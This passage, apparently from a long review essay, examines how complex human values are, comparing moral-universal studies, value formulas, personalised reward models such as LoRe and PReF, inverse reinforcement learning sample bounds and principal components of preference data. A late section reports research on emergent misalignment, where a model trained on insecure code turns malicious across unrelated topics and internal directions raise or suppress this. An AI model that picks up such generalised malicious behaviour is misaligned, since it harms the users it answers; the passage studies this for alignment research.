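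The agreement is also very general. Nearly every society valued respect for property, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own other people. Family seemed to come before the group in some places and after it in others. If every society calls all seven behaviours good, they share at most seven bits of content, one for each choice between good and bad. Those bits are only informative to someone who already knows what counts as family or property, so an AI could not use them alone to work out, for example, whether a widow owns the field she farms.

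### Many kinds of value or a few basic ones

Even if people agreed on many judgements, the amount of information in those judgements would depend on how they are related. On one view, each person has many kinds of value that work differently. Somebody might go to as much trouble to get mangoes as to observe a religious ban on alcohol. But a small discount may persuade them to buy apples instead, while an offer of money to drink a glass of wine may insult them. People also have more reason to exaggerate their political convictions than their taste in toothpaste. A single number for the strength of a preference leaves out what kind of value it is, which helps predict how the person will respond to a bribe or an audience.

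This variety makes it unlikely that one principle, such as pleasure, generates everything people care about. A description of human values could still be fairly short if it needed only a dozen kinds of judgement and a short rule for each. Grouping judgements by kind saves space, because one rule about how people treat sacred things can cover many separate taboos. The length depends on how much one would still have to list within each kind, such as which things are sacred.

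De Font-Reaulx also objects to recording only how much people value each outcome, but his objection is that this leaves out their reasons. He imagines a woman called Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu, not because she values vaccination for its own sake, but because she values not having flu and believes that the vaccine will help. Anyone who knows that value and that belief can work out that she will value being vaccinated, even if she has never mentioned it. He argues that most particular values follow from more basic ones in this way, and that human values are therefore not irreducibly complex.

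His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, meaning what it is worth to the person for its own sake, and the xᵢ are other outcomes that o could make more or less likely. Impact is the difference between the value the person would expect with o and without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

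P stands for the person's own beliefs about how likely things are. Suppose that a sting is worth −100 to Macron's cousin and no sting is worth 0. If the cousin believes that a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of a sting from 0 to 5 per cent, the impact is −5. If the cousin has no intrinsic feelings about scorpions, the scorpion's total value to the cousin is also −5. The −100 also helps to determine how the cousin values a wasps' nest by the window or a hole in the mosquito net.

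If a few basic values can generate thousands of judgements like this, most of the information in a long list of agreed judgements is in P, which concerns scorpions and viruses rather than what anybody wants. An AI needs such knowledge anyway, so the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity of human values given knowledge of the world. This could be small even if a full list of what people want would fill a library. The approach also extends to unprecedented events, where statistics about other people's preferences are little help. Spotify can predict whether somebody will like a song from the listening habits of similar people, but there is no comparable data for a new kind of catastrophe, because no one has lived through one.

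But the formula allows any number of basic values. If every outcome had its own r, the formula would be true but wouldn't shorten a description of human values. De Font-Reaulx doesn't say how many outcomes have intrinsic value, and he accepts that the simplest proposal, that basic value is just pleasure and pain, is empirically implausible. He cites many neuroscience studies suggesting that the brain calculates expected value in a common currency. That would explain how people can weigh a holiday against a pay rise, but they could still want any number of things for their own sake.

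Our confidence about Macron's cousin is also weaker evidence than it seems. We could reach it by reasoning from the cousin's interest in staying healthy, as de Font-Reaulx does. But we could also imagine a scorpion in our own bedroom, notice our horror, and assume the cousin would feel the same. This second method works however complicated the source of the horror is, because we share that source with the cousin. Its success shows only that one person's values take few bits to describe given another's, which everyone in this dispute can accept.

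### How to tell which view is right

One test is to change what somebody believes. If people dislike having a scorpion in their bedroom only because it might sting them, they should stop minding once they are convinced that it cannot hurt them. Any aversion that remains is intrinsic or comes from some other basic value, and may have to go on the list separately.

Several commentators on the paper by Curry and colleagues describe moral judgements that cooperation does not seem to explain fully. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban discuss the ban on selling kidneys, which people often justify by saying that sellers might face undue pressure or that voluntary donations would fall. Smith and Kurzban cite evidence that these concerns are inflated, and argue that the opposition comes from a belief that the body is sacred. They also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to kill one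 sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged the two acts equally wrong. The psychologist Paul Bloom adds that people everywhere seem to care about the treatment of corpses and about other people's sex lives, though it is hard to see how either involves cooperation.

Curry and colleagues reply that their theory covers more than it appears to. Corpses can spread disease, so their disposal affects other people. Hitting someone is wrong as an unprovoked attack but acceptable as self-defence or punishment. A theory of cooperation predicts this difference, but a simple rule against harm does not. Where a reply like this works, one principle replaces several entries on the list. People need not have the principle in mind when they judge, because a short rule that reproduces their judgements is still a short description of them. But the rule has to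 get the details right, and Curry and colleagues concede that they don't yet know whether their theory can explain all of morality.

Each side can always find another example, so single cases won't settle the matter. A better test would measure how the list of basic values grows as people judge more outcomes. Researchers could ask people to judge 1,000 varied outcomes and say what they think each would lead to, then look for the smallest set of basic values that accounts for the judgements on which nearly everyone agrees. They could repeat this with 10,000 and 100,000 outcomes. If the number of basic values levelled off, a short list would account for the shared judgements. If it kept growing in proportion to the number of outcomes, de Font-Reaulx's argument would fail, at least for the basic values the researchers had thought of trying.

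The outcomes would have to include strange ones, such as a drug that makes prisoners perfectly content. Health, comfort, company and freedom tend to go together in ordinary life, so a model that included only one or two of them might predict most judgements about ordinary outcomes quite well.

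## Personalised reward models: a few numbers per user on top of a shared scorer

AI developers face a version of the value generalization problem whenever they train a chatbot, because they must predict which answers people will like from a limited sample of people's choices. They usually use a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Some recent reward models are personalised, and store what all users have in common separately from what is particular to each user, so we can compare the sizes of the two parts.

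### Learning a score from choices

Developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then assume that a response with score r₁ beats one with score r₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring one 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. A choice the network gave a 5 per cent chance adds far more to this sum than one it gave 95 per cent, so the worst predictions cause the largest corrections.

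Like factor analysis, this method involves subtraction, in this case of one response's score from another's. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the difference. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, while those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs imply the same choices, so the choices can't show whether people found the first pair better than the second.

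Unlike a factor analysis, which drops preferences that everyone shares, a reward model keeps the average across people. If every user prefers a true answer to a false one, that preference appears in everyone's choices, so the network has more evidence for it than for anything else. This makes unanimous preferences the easiest for a reward model to learn.

### Splitting the score in two

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices. If half the users want formal answers and half want casual ones, it will score the two styles about equally and satisfy neither group. Training a separate model for each person avoids this problem but takes a lot of data. In one experiment in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a single user would have needed to make more than 500 comparisons. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that on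 one task, writing product reviews, models trained on individual users' data did worse than a model trained on everyone's data.

Factorised reward models are a compromise. The developer trains K scoring functions φ₁ to φ_K, which are the same for everyone, and gives each user u a list of K weights. The user's score for response y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y)

Suppose that φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards detail. A short response scores 4 on φ₁ and 1 on φ₂, and a long response scores 1 and 3. Somebody with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the short response 3.4 and the long one 1.4, and will choose the short one 88 per cent of the time. Somebody with the weights reversed gives them 1.6 and 2.6, and will choose the long one 73 per cent of the time. In real systems, training usually finds the functions and the weights together, and researchers try to work out afterwards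 what each function responds to.

This looks like the factor model, with weights in place of factor scores and scoring functions in place of loadings, but it has no separate average profile μ. The average user's score comes from applying the average weights to the same functions. The functions therefore have to contain both what people agree on and how they differ, as in the uncentred analyses that Kim and You studied.

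### LoRe and the attempts to repeat it

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a particularly simple version in *LoRe*. The name, short for low-rank reward modelling, refers to the assumption that a few scoring functions and a few weights per person could reproduce a table of everybody's scores for every response.

Bose and colleagues started with a reward model that other researchers had trained, and left it unchanged. For each prompt and response, the model produces an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Each of LoRe's scoring functions is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it has 4,096 parameters. They chose the number of functions, from a range of 2 to 50, by checking which worked best on held-out data. Each user has one weight for each function. These weights can't be negative, and they add up to one.

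Because of the rule about weights, LoRe cannot represent a user who disagrees with all of its scoring functions about which of two responses is better. If every scoring function puts response A above response B, every user's score does too, because a weighted average of positive differences is always positive.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They trained LoRe on 643 of these people, then fitted weights for another 643 whose choices were not used in training. Each person supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0 per cent of people's other choices, against 62.5 per cent for one model fitted to everyone. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so LoRe had, on average, fewer than four bits of feedback about each new person.

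That is a large improvement from very little information, and later studies haven't reproduced it. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on PRISM with embeddings from the same family of reward models. LoRe scored 63.0 per cent, slightly below the 64.4 per cent scored by a single model for everyone. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) used a smaller network, and LoRe scored 60.0 per cent to the single model's 60.1. Xu and colleagues tested LoRe on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. For new users, LoRe scored 78.4 per cent and the single model 78.1.

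The table shows accuracy on new users only, in per cent, with the single model's figure first and LoRe's second.

| Study | PRISM | Summaries of Reddit posts | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0 → 71.0 | 60.0 → 66.2 | 93.1 → 96.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2 → 63.1 | 67.8 → 68.6 | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2 → 59.7 | 59.0 → 61.0 | 94.6 → 92.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | not tested | 64.3 → 68.4 | 89.0 → 94.0 |

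All three later teams were presenting their own methods, so they may have tuned LoRe less carefully than its inventors did. But they had no reason to favour the single model either, and it beat LoRe on PRISM both times. The original comparison on Reddit summaries may also have used a weak single model, since Bose and colleagues' model scored only 60.0 per cent, while Cai and colleagues' scored 67.8. LoRe still beat the single model on Reddit in all four studies. Bose and colleagues had 50 comparisons from each new user there, so four comparisons may be too few to learn much about a person.

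The simulated users provide the least evidence about people. Each one is a random mixture of ten existing reward models, with weights that add up to one, so their preferences have at most ten dimensions by design. LoRe assumes this same structure. High accuracy on these users shows that a method can recover a simple structure when one exists.

On real people, the newer methods beat the single model by only one to three percentage points. Cai and colleagues reached 65.3 per cent on PRISM with two scoring functions, and Lee and colleagues reached 61.8. On Arena votes, Xu and colleagues reached 81.0 per cent for new users. A third or more of the choices in PRISM remain unpredicted, and nobody knows how many reflect stable preferences that a few weights miss and how many are noise. No model covered by *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test designed around individual preferences, got above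 76 per cent in any domain, which also suggests there is room for improvement.

### PReF and its human test

The shared part of PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' system, is a language model with half a billion parameters, trained to output six or eight scores for each response instead of one. A user's weights on these scores can be negative, so PReF, unlike LoRe, can represent somebody who dislikes what one of the scores rewards.

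PReF needs about 10 to 20 answers from a new user. To learn as much as possible from each one, it picks the pair of responses on which the predictions of the weight vectors that are still plausible after the previous answers differ most. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

To test PReF on people, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 to learn the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 paired a default answer from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a version of that answer revised to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). Some preferred it nearly always, while others were almost indifferent.

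The volunteers never compared responses fitted to themselves with responses fitted to someone else, so part of the 67 per cent could come from revisions that most people would like.

The scoring functions in this experiment were learned from GPT-4o's choices, not people's. GPT-4o played 84 imaginary users, each with two traits from a list of 14, such as liking verbose or informal answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues had another language model label what PReF had learned, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal", so the system had recovered some of the traits they had put in. Eight weights per user on top of these functions were enough to please real people, which is impressive. But GPT-4o's judgements of what makes an answer formal or verbose were already good, and the volunteers evidently agreed with them enough for the weights to be useful.

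### How big is each part?

The table compares the shared network with one user's weights. LoRe and the method of Cai and colleagues both use embeddings from reward models built on Llama 3.1, a language model with about eight billion parameters.

| System | Parameters in the shared network | Weights per user |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | about 8 billion | 2 to 50 |
| Cai and colleagues | about 8 billion | 2 |
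| Lee and colleagues | about 0.6 billion | 8 or 12 |
| PReF | about 0.5 billion | 6 or 8 |

The shared part is between 50 million and four billion times as large as the individual part. But the shared network has to interpret text before it can score it, so its parameters encode grammar, facts and much else besides values. PReF would still have half a billion parameters if everyone wanted only brevity. The ratios therefore don't show that what people have in common is vastly bigger than what distinguishes them.

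The number of parameters in a reward model is only loosely related to how much information it holds about people's preferences. When Lee and colleagues replaced their shared network with one 13 times as large, accuracy on PRISM rose from 60.9 to 61.6 per cent, and the larger network is unlikely to hold 13 times as much information about what people want.

Counting only the parameters that LoRe adds would miss some of the shared content. Each scoring function has just 4,096 parameters, but it works on embeddings from a network that other researchers had already trained on human preferences. Some of the shared content is in that network, and no one has a way to separate it from the network's knowledge of language.

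### What Arena users want

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, report both the average preference and the spread around it, which neither a factor analysis nor a standard reward model does. They analysed 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Their statistical model predicts each vote from the prompt, the chatbots that wrote the two responses, the accuracy of those responses, and 13 features of their style and tone.

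Accuracy has the largest effect. A language model rated every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and an average user would choose a response rated 7 over a similar one rated 3 about 73 per cent of the time, but would choose a 10 over a 7 only 57 per cent of the time. Users also differ in how much they care about accuracy, and by the model's estimate, 16 per cent give it no weight.

Tastes in style are more divided. The average user is nearly indifferent to links, with a preference of −0.06 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the standard deviation across users is 1.5. A user one standard deviation above the average would choose a response with a link over an identical one without it 81 per cent of the time, and a user one standard deviation below would do so 17 per cent of the time. Emoji and tables divide people in the same way. Most users like tables, but 42 per cent would rather not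 have one. For length, the average preference for longer responses is larger than the spread across users, and only 9 per cent prefer shorter ones. A study that measured only differences between people would rank links among the features that matter most and give little weight to the preference for longer answers that nearly everyone shares.

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much knowing a user's tastes would help. They simulated a service that gets a response from each of ten chatbots and shows the user one of them, and compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten on average. The service would win 54 per cent of these comparisons if it chose according to the prompt alone, and 65 per cent if it also took the user's tastes into account. Much of this advantage comes from having ten responses to choose from, since a service that used the user's tastes still won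 61 per cent when all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These win rates are predictions about simulated users. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as coming from a different person, so they estimated how tastes vary across votes without following anyone over time. Some of that variation could be one person wanting a table on Monday and a short paragraph on Tuesday, which would make knowing the user less useful. Individual tastes are also hard to measure from a few votes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard ranking method and 0.04 with another, even though both used the same votes, so a low correlation isn't good evidence that a person has unusual tastes.

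The statistical model has only 200 parameters, and 105 of these just record how much people like particular chatbots for reasons the other variables don't capture. This description of what Arena users want is so short because other networks had already analysed the text. One scored the accuracy of each response to its prompt, and another classified its tone. The 200 parameters are therefore closer to the conditional complexity of users' preferences, given a great deal of knowledge about language and the world.

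### Few dimensions by design

In all of these systems, the designers assumed rather than discovered that people's preferences have few dimensions. They then chose the number of scoring functions that gave the best predictions.

The number of functions that works best depends heavily on how much data each person supplies. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six functions helped little, but they gave PReF only 40 answers per user. Extra weights are hard to estimate from so few answers, so the gains could level off at six even if people differed in hundreds of ways. Lee and colleagues found that 8 or 12 functions worked best, with 12 on PRISM, where they had about ten comparisons for each new user. The amount of data per person also affects the number of principal components found in such data, which Shenfeld and colleagues cite to support their choice of six.

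They also had to change PRISM before they could use it. Its participants had answered different prompts, so the team had GPT-4o play them, using their profiles, and supply about 50 judgements per pair of responses. Before that, the team had filtered out prompts that were unlikely to be controversial, much as questionnaire designers remove questions on which everybody agrees. Even in the original PRISM, people were choosing between chatbot responses, which are rarely gibberish or insults. A single model that gets 64 per cent of these choices right might do far better on pairs where one response was obviously terrible.

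In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain why assuming few dimensions can help even when the assumption isn't quite true. Any two options differ in thousands of ways, and a few choices aren't enough to identify which differences mattered. For example, a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably preferred small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing each option, then condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. In two experiments with about 450 people each, a model restricted to these dimensions predicted people's choices better than one restricted to random directions.

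The named dimensions captured only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between the options' embeddings for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6 per cent for chatbot responses. Most of that variation may matter to nobody, like differences in alphabetical order, but some of it may matter to people in ways the language model didn't list.

### Adding one more person

Fitting a new user to one of these systems is fast, because the shared functions stay fixed and the system only has to find a handful of weights. Lee and colleagues timed this step at 83 to 114 milliseconds per user for LoRe, PReF and a similar system, and at 0.6 milliseconds for their own. A million new users would therefore take PReF more than 30 hours and their own system less than ten minutes. Eight weights for each of those users would be eight million numbers, less than 2 per cent of the number of parameters in PReF's shared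 network.

In the example of the thousand outcomes, each additional person required only 8 more bits. Similarly, 15 answers from a PReF user carry at most 15 bits, although the weights fitted to those answers leave many of the user's choices unexplained.

Another simple way to describe a person is in words. Fradkin and colleagues converted each simulated user's tastes into a short instruction and added it to Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt. The resulting responses won 68 per cent of comparisons with the model's ordinary ones, slightly more than the 65 per cent from choosing among ten chatbots' responses with full knowledge of the user. However, they wrote the instructions from the same tastes they used to judge the responses, and real people may describe themselves less well. Shenfeld and colleagues tried instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves. The resulting responses won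 61.9 per cent of comparisons with unpersonalised ones, against 76.7 per cent for PReF after five answers. A language model playing the participants judged both sets of comparisons.

Both methods rely on what the system has already learned. A user can ask for tables and no emoji in a few words because the chatbot has already learned what those are, and PReF needs only eight weights because its scoring functions already measure qualities such as formality and length. If somebody judges responses by a standard that none of the functions can express, no choice of weights will fit them well, however many questions they answer. Developers would have to retrain the shared part, which takes nearly all the work.

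## An argument that low-dimensional values make alignment feasible

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post from between October 2025 and February 2026, argues that an AI can learn human values only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels. If values had a thousand independent dimensions, an AI would need billions of examples of human behaviour to infer them, and alignment would be close to hopeless. The designers of personalised reward models claim much less for low dimensionality.

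The post argues that if the brain compresses many considerations into a few signals and loses detail on the way, contradictions in human values are to be expected, and the same compression may make those values learnable. This reverses the common worry that human values are too contradictory for an AI to learn. The post doesn't commit to particular channels, but it was written with the theory of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in mind. Byrnes distinguishes between the parts of the brain that learn and an innate "steering system", in and around the brainstem, that supplies drives and rewards. Having only a few channels would also have made evolution easier, because a small genetic change could then alter one behaviour without upsetting the rest.

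The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers. But its case that complex values would be unlearnable depends on those numbers.

### Learning from an expert

The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a computer to learn tasks such as driving by watching an expert, because people who drive well can't state exactly how they trade off speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. The programmer supplies k features, each of which measures something about the current situation s on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether the car has just hit another. The expert's reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the features:

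R(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)

The program is given the features φ but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than one, so the expert looks about ten steps ahead if γ is 0.9 and about a hundred if it is 0.99.

The program uses the demonstrations to calculate how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average. It then looks for a policy, or rule for acting, that accumulates nearly the same amounts. It starts with a random policy, finds the weights for which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats. Once the k totals nearly match, the new policy earns nearly as much reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

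More demonstrations make the estimated totals more accurate. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's total reward will be no more than ε below the expert's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With ten weights and γ at 0.99, the first part of the formula is 20/0.001², or 20 million, and the logarithm is about 6, which gives 120 million demonstrations. With 1,000 weights, the formula gives 21 billion. At the shorter horizon, the two figures are 1.2 million and 212 million. Reducing the weights from 1,000 to ten therefore cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of 177, which the post rounds to 200. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, though it notes that the smaller number wouldn't be easy either.

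### How many demonstrations are needed?

Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives a number of demonstrations that "suffices" for learning, and their proof doesn't rule out learning from far fewer. To show that complex values are unlearnable, one would need a number of demonstrations below which learning fails.

Their own experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, an expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features and γ at 0.99. With the post's settings, the formula would give about a billion demonstrations, but the program came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that involved trying to hit as many other cars as possible. The program produced a recognisable imitation of each style from a single demonstration.

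The post's tolerance, ε = 0.1, is also much stricter than the 10 per cent stated in the post. A driver who earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would have a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, so an ε of 0.1 is 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. A tolerance of 10 per cent of that score would reduce the number of demonstrations by a factor of 10,000.

A later theorem removes most of the remaining penalty for complexity. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove that a different algorithm needs no more than

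m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε′ is a third of ε if other sources of error are negligible. The number of weights now appears only inside the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng had required each of the k totals to be more accurate as k grew, in case the errors accumulated. But the sizes of the weights sum to at most one, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any single total. Syed and Schapire believe, after an exchange with Abbeel, that the improvement applies to the original algorithm too.

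| Bound, with γ = 0.99 | 10 weights | 1,000 weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 as in the post | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10% of a perfect score | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, 10% of a perfect score | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

Counting bits gives a true minimum. Suppose that each weight needs 8 bits and that the learner initially considers every combination equally likely. If it can ask only yes-or-no questions, it needs at least 80 answers to identify ten weights and 8,000 to identify a thousand. Having fewer dimensions therefore helps, as Abbeel and Ng saw in the grid experiment, where the program learned from fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which features carried any reward. But needing 8,000 answers would hardly make alignment impossible.

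### Features that someone has to supply

These calculations assume that the learner already has the right features. In a footnote about driving, Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward might just be "our personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but hard to model as a function of the situations a driver meets. If somebody supplied a feature that measured happiness correctly in every situation, k would be 1 and the bound would be at its lowest. But to supply that feature, the programmer in Yudkowsky's illustration, who struggles to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI, would have to solve nearly the whole problem before the first demonstration.

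At the other extreme, a programmer could create a separate feature for every combination of situation and action. Every reward function is then a weighted sum of these features. Each feature is trivial to define, but k is enormous. The same values can therefore have one dimension or billions, depending on how much the features already contain. Abbeel and Ng leave the automatic construction of features as an important open problem.

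*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* has a result closer to the complexity-of-value thesis. It studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each of many questions and has to produce correct answers to new ones. The number of demonstrations the paper's method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible reward functions. In base 2, that logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out one reward function. Suppose there are ten features, each of which takes 1,000 bytes to define and has an 8-bit weight. The weights take 80 bits and the feature definitions take 80,000, so counting only the weights would underestimate the number of bits needed by a factor of about a thousand.

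This correction doesn't change the direction of the post's argument, since simpler values should still be easier to learn. But the number of bits has to be small, and a small k doesn't show that it is.

Imitating an expert is also different from learning what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng guarantee good performance only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and they note that the program may never recover the expert's true reward function. If the right-hand lane is always the safest one in the demonstrations, the program can't distinguish an expert who wants to be safe from one who wants to be on the right. It will drive well until it reaches a road where the right-hand lane isn't the safest. The alignment argument is mostly about situations like this, where goals that matched in the demonstrations call for different actions.

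### Principal components of preference data

The post also offers evidence that people's preferences are low-dimensional, mainly from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took about 550,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled with the response the rater chose, and used an existing reward model to turn each response into an embedding of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences and used each component as a scoring rule.

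With the smaller reward model, the first component alone picked the better response 73.5 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 73.3 per cent for a scorer trained in the usual way. Later components were more specialised. The tenth, for example, was right about humour 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for the trained scorer. Most of the best performers among the first 100 components were in the first 40, which the post cites as support for a low-dimensional picture.

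This analysis uses pairs of responses as its rows of data and doesn't identify the people who chose between them. GPT models made some of the choices. The components therefore describe how chatbot responses differ, and the usual point that factors measure differences between people doesn't apply.

The components also depend little on what people prefer. They are calculated from averages of products of differences, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the products unchanged, since (−3) × (−2) is the same as 3 × 2. The choices affect the components only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts at the start. That average represents how chosen responses are generally better than rejected ones, so subtracting it removes the most widely shared preference, as a factor analysis of a survey also does. Luo and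 colleagues use the choices later, when they decide how much weight to give each component. Earlier choices of the same kind also shaped the embeddings, because the reward models that produced them were trained on preference data.

A comparison with random directions suggests how much the embeddings contribute. The table shows percentage accuracy on a test of five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour. Before the test, the systems in the last two columns used five examples of the relevant kind of preference to weight their 100 directions.

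| Reward model | One trained scorer | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 71.4 | 77.1 or 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84.4 | 82.3 or 87.5 | 93.1 |

The random directions have two figures because the team sampled them in two ways. Principal components work best, but with the smaller model even random directions give much of the improvement. Five examples can help this much because the embedding already represents humour and rigour, so the examples only need to show which one matters here.

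Luo and colleagues also don't conclude that a few dimensions are enough. They found that performance improved until they used about 100 components, ten times as many as in the post's favourable case, and they argue that a single score cannot represent the full range of human preferences. They didn't examine the components after the hundredth, so they can't say whether those contain noise or subtler preferences.

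The post proposes a test in which researchers ask people more and more questions about their values and see when the answers stop improving predictions. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should tail off at around 150 comparisons. Existing systems level off sooner. PReF needs 10 to 20 answers, and Luo and colleagues' system stopped improving on one benchmark after about 15 examples. But the point where improvement stops depends on the predictor's prior training. An untrained network would need far more comparisons to predict the same people's answers, because it would first have to learn language.

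### Four components in a small language model

The post's other main source, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), examines how training a language model to behave well changes it internally. Chaudhury compared two versions of a billion-parameter model, one from before this training and one from after. The experiment gave both the same text, copied the internal activity of one layer from the trained version into the untrained one, and measured how far this shifted the untrained version towards the responses that people preferred. The shift was greatest for the middle layers. Copying only the four largest components of the activity had almost the same effect as copying all of it.

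This is a small experiment, with one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses. The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the variance the four components explain. The figure in the text, which the post quotes, is about 15 per cent, but a table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the four components contained nearly all the variance in the layer, so they would be expected to work almost as well as the whole layer.

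Even for the more impressive figure, the trained model had to process each response before there was any activity to copy. The four components hold its judgements, which the layers below computed. The experiment may show that training a model to behave well changes it in a simple way once it has learned about language and people. That change would have low conditional complexity, given everything the model learned earlier. The post suggests that low dimensionality might explain why constitutional AI, in which a model learns from its own judgements of responses according to a written list of principles, works better than expected. Low conditional complexity fits this case as well, because a list that mentions harm and honesty can be short only if the model has already learned what those words mean.

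### One direction for good and evil

A commenter on the post offered more striking evidence, known as emergent misalignment. When researchers train a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it often starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In many cases, a single direction in the model's internal activity seems to control this effect. Adding more of that direction makes the model behave worse, and removing it makes the model behave better. The commenter inferred that a very small part of the model underlies its understanding of morality, and hoped that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, discussed a similar possibility in an interview with Qureshi (2026).

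Other research partly supports this. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction taken from one misaligned model also reduced bad behaviour in models trained on different data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, models can learn to misbehave in only one area, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. A model apparently has some compact way of being bad in general, and using it is easier than building something more specific.

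Moral behaviour does not depend on a single direction, though. The same work on convergent representations found a second direction that also produces misalignment but is almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). The two seem to have similar effects later in the network. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies several internal features that can each restore good behaviour. *Structural Value Alignment* cites a 2025 study by Ponkshe and colleagues that looked for a set of directions governing only safe behaviour and found none. The directions that made a model safer also made it more useful.

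Another commenter raised an objection that would hold even if there were exactly one direction. A language model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant". Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a number for how strongly that direction is active, because the number is informative only to something that already knows what an elephant is. A direction for goodness likewise shows how the model rates whatever it is considering, but doesn't contain the knowledge the model uses to reach that rating.

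The first commenter largely accepted this, and suggested that the model's conception of goodness lies in the weights that connect the direction to everything else it has learned. The commenter still expected values to be fairly simple in another sense. If one rated every possible action by how good it is, the commenter thought, fewer than ten principal components would explain most of the variation. That may be true, but the share explained depends on which actions are rated. Most ordinary actions may be easy to rate by their kindness or honesty, and the remaining 5 per cent of the variation could include cases like the universe full of tiny learning programs that Yudkowsky's AI proposed.

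### The same direction under opposite preferences

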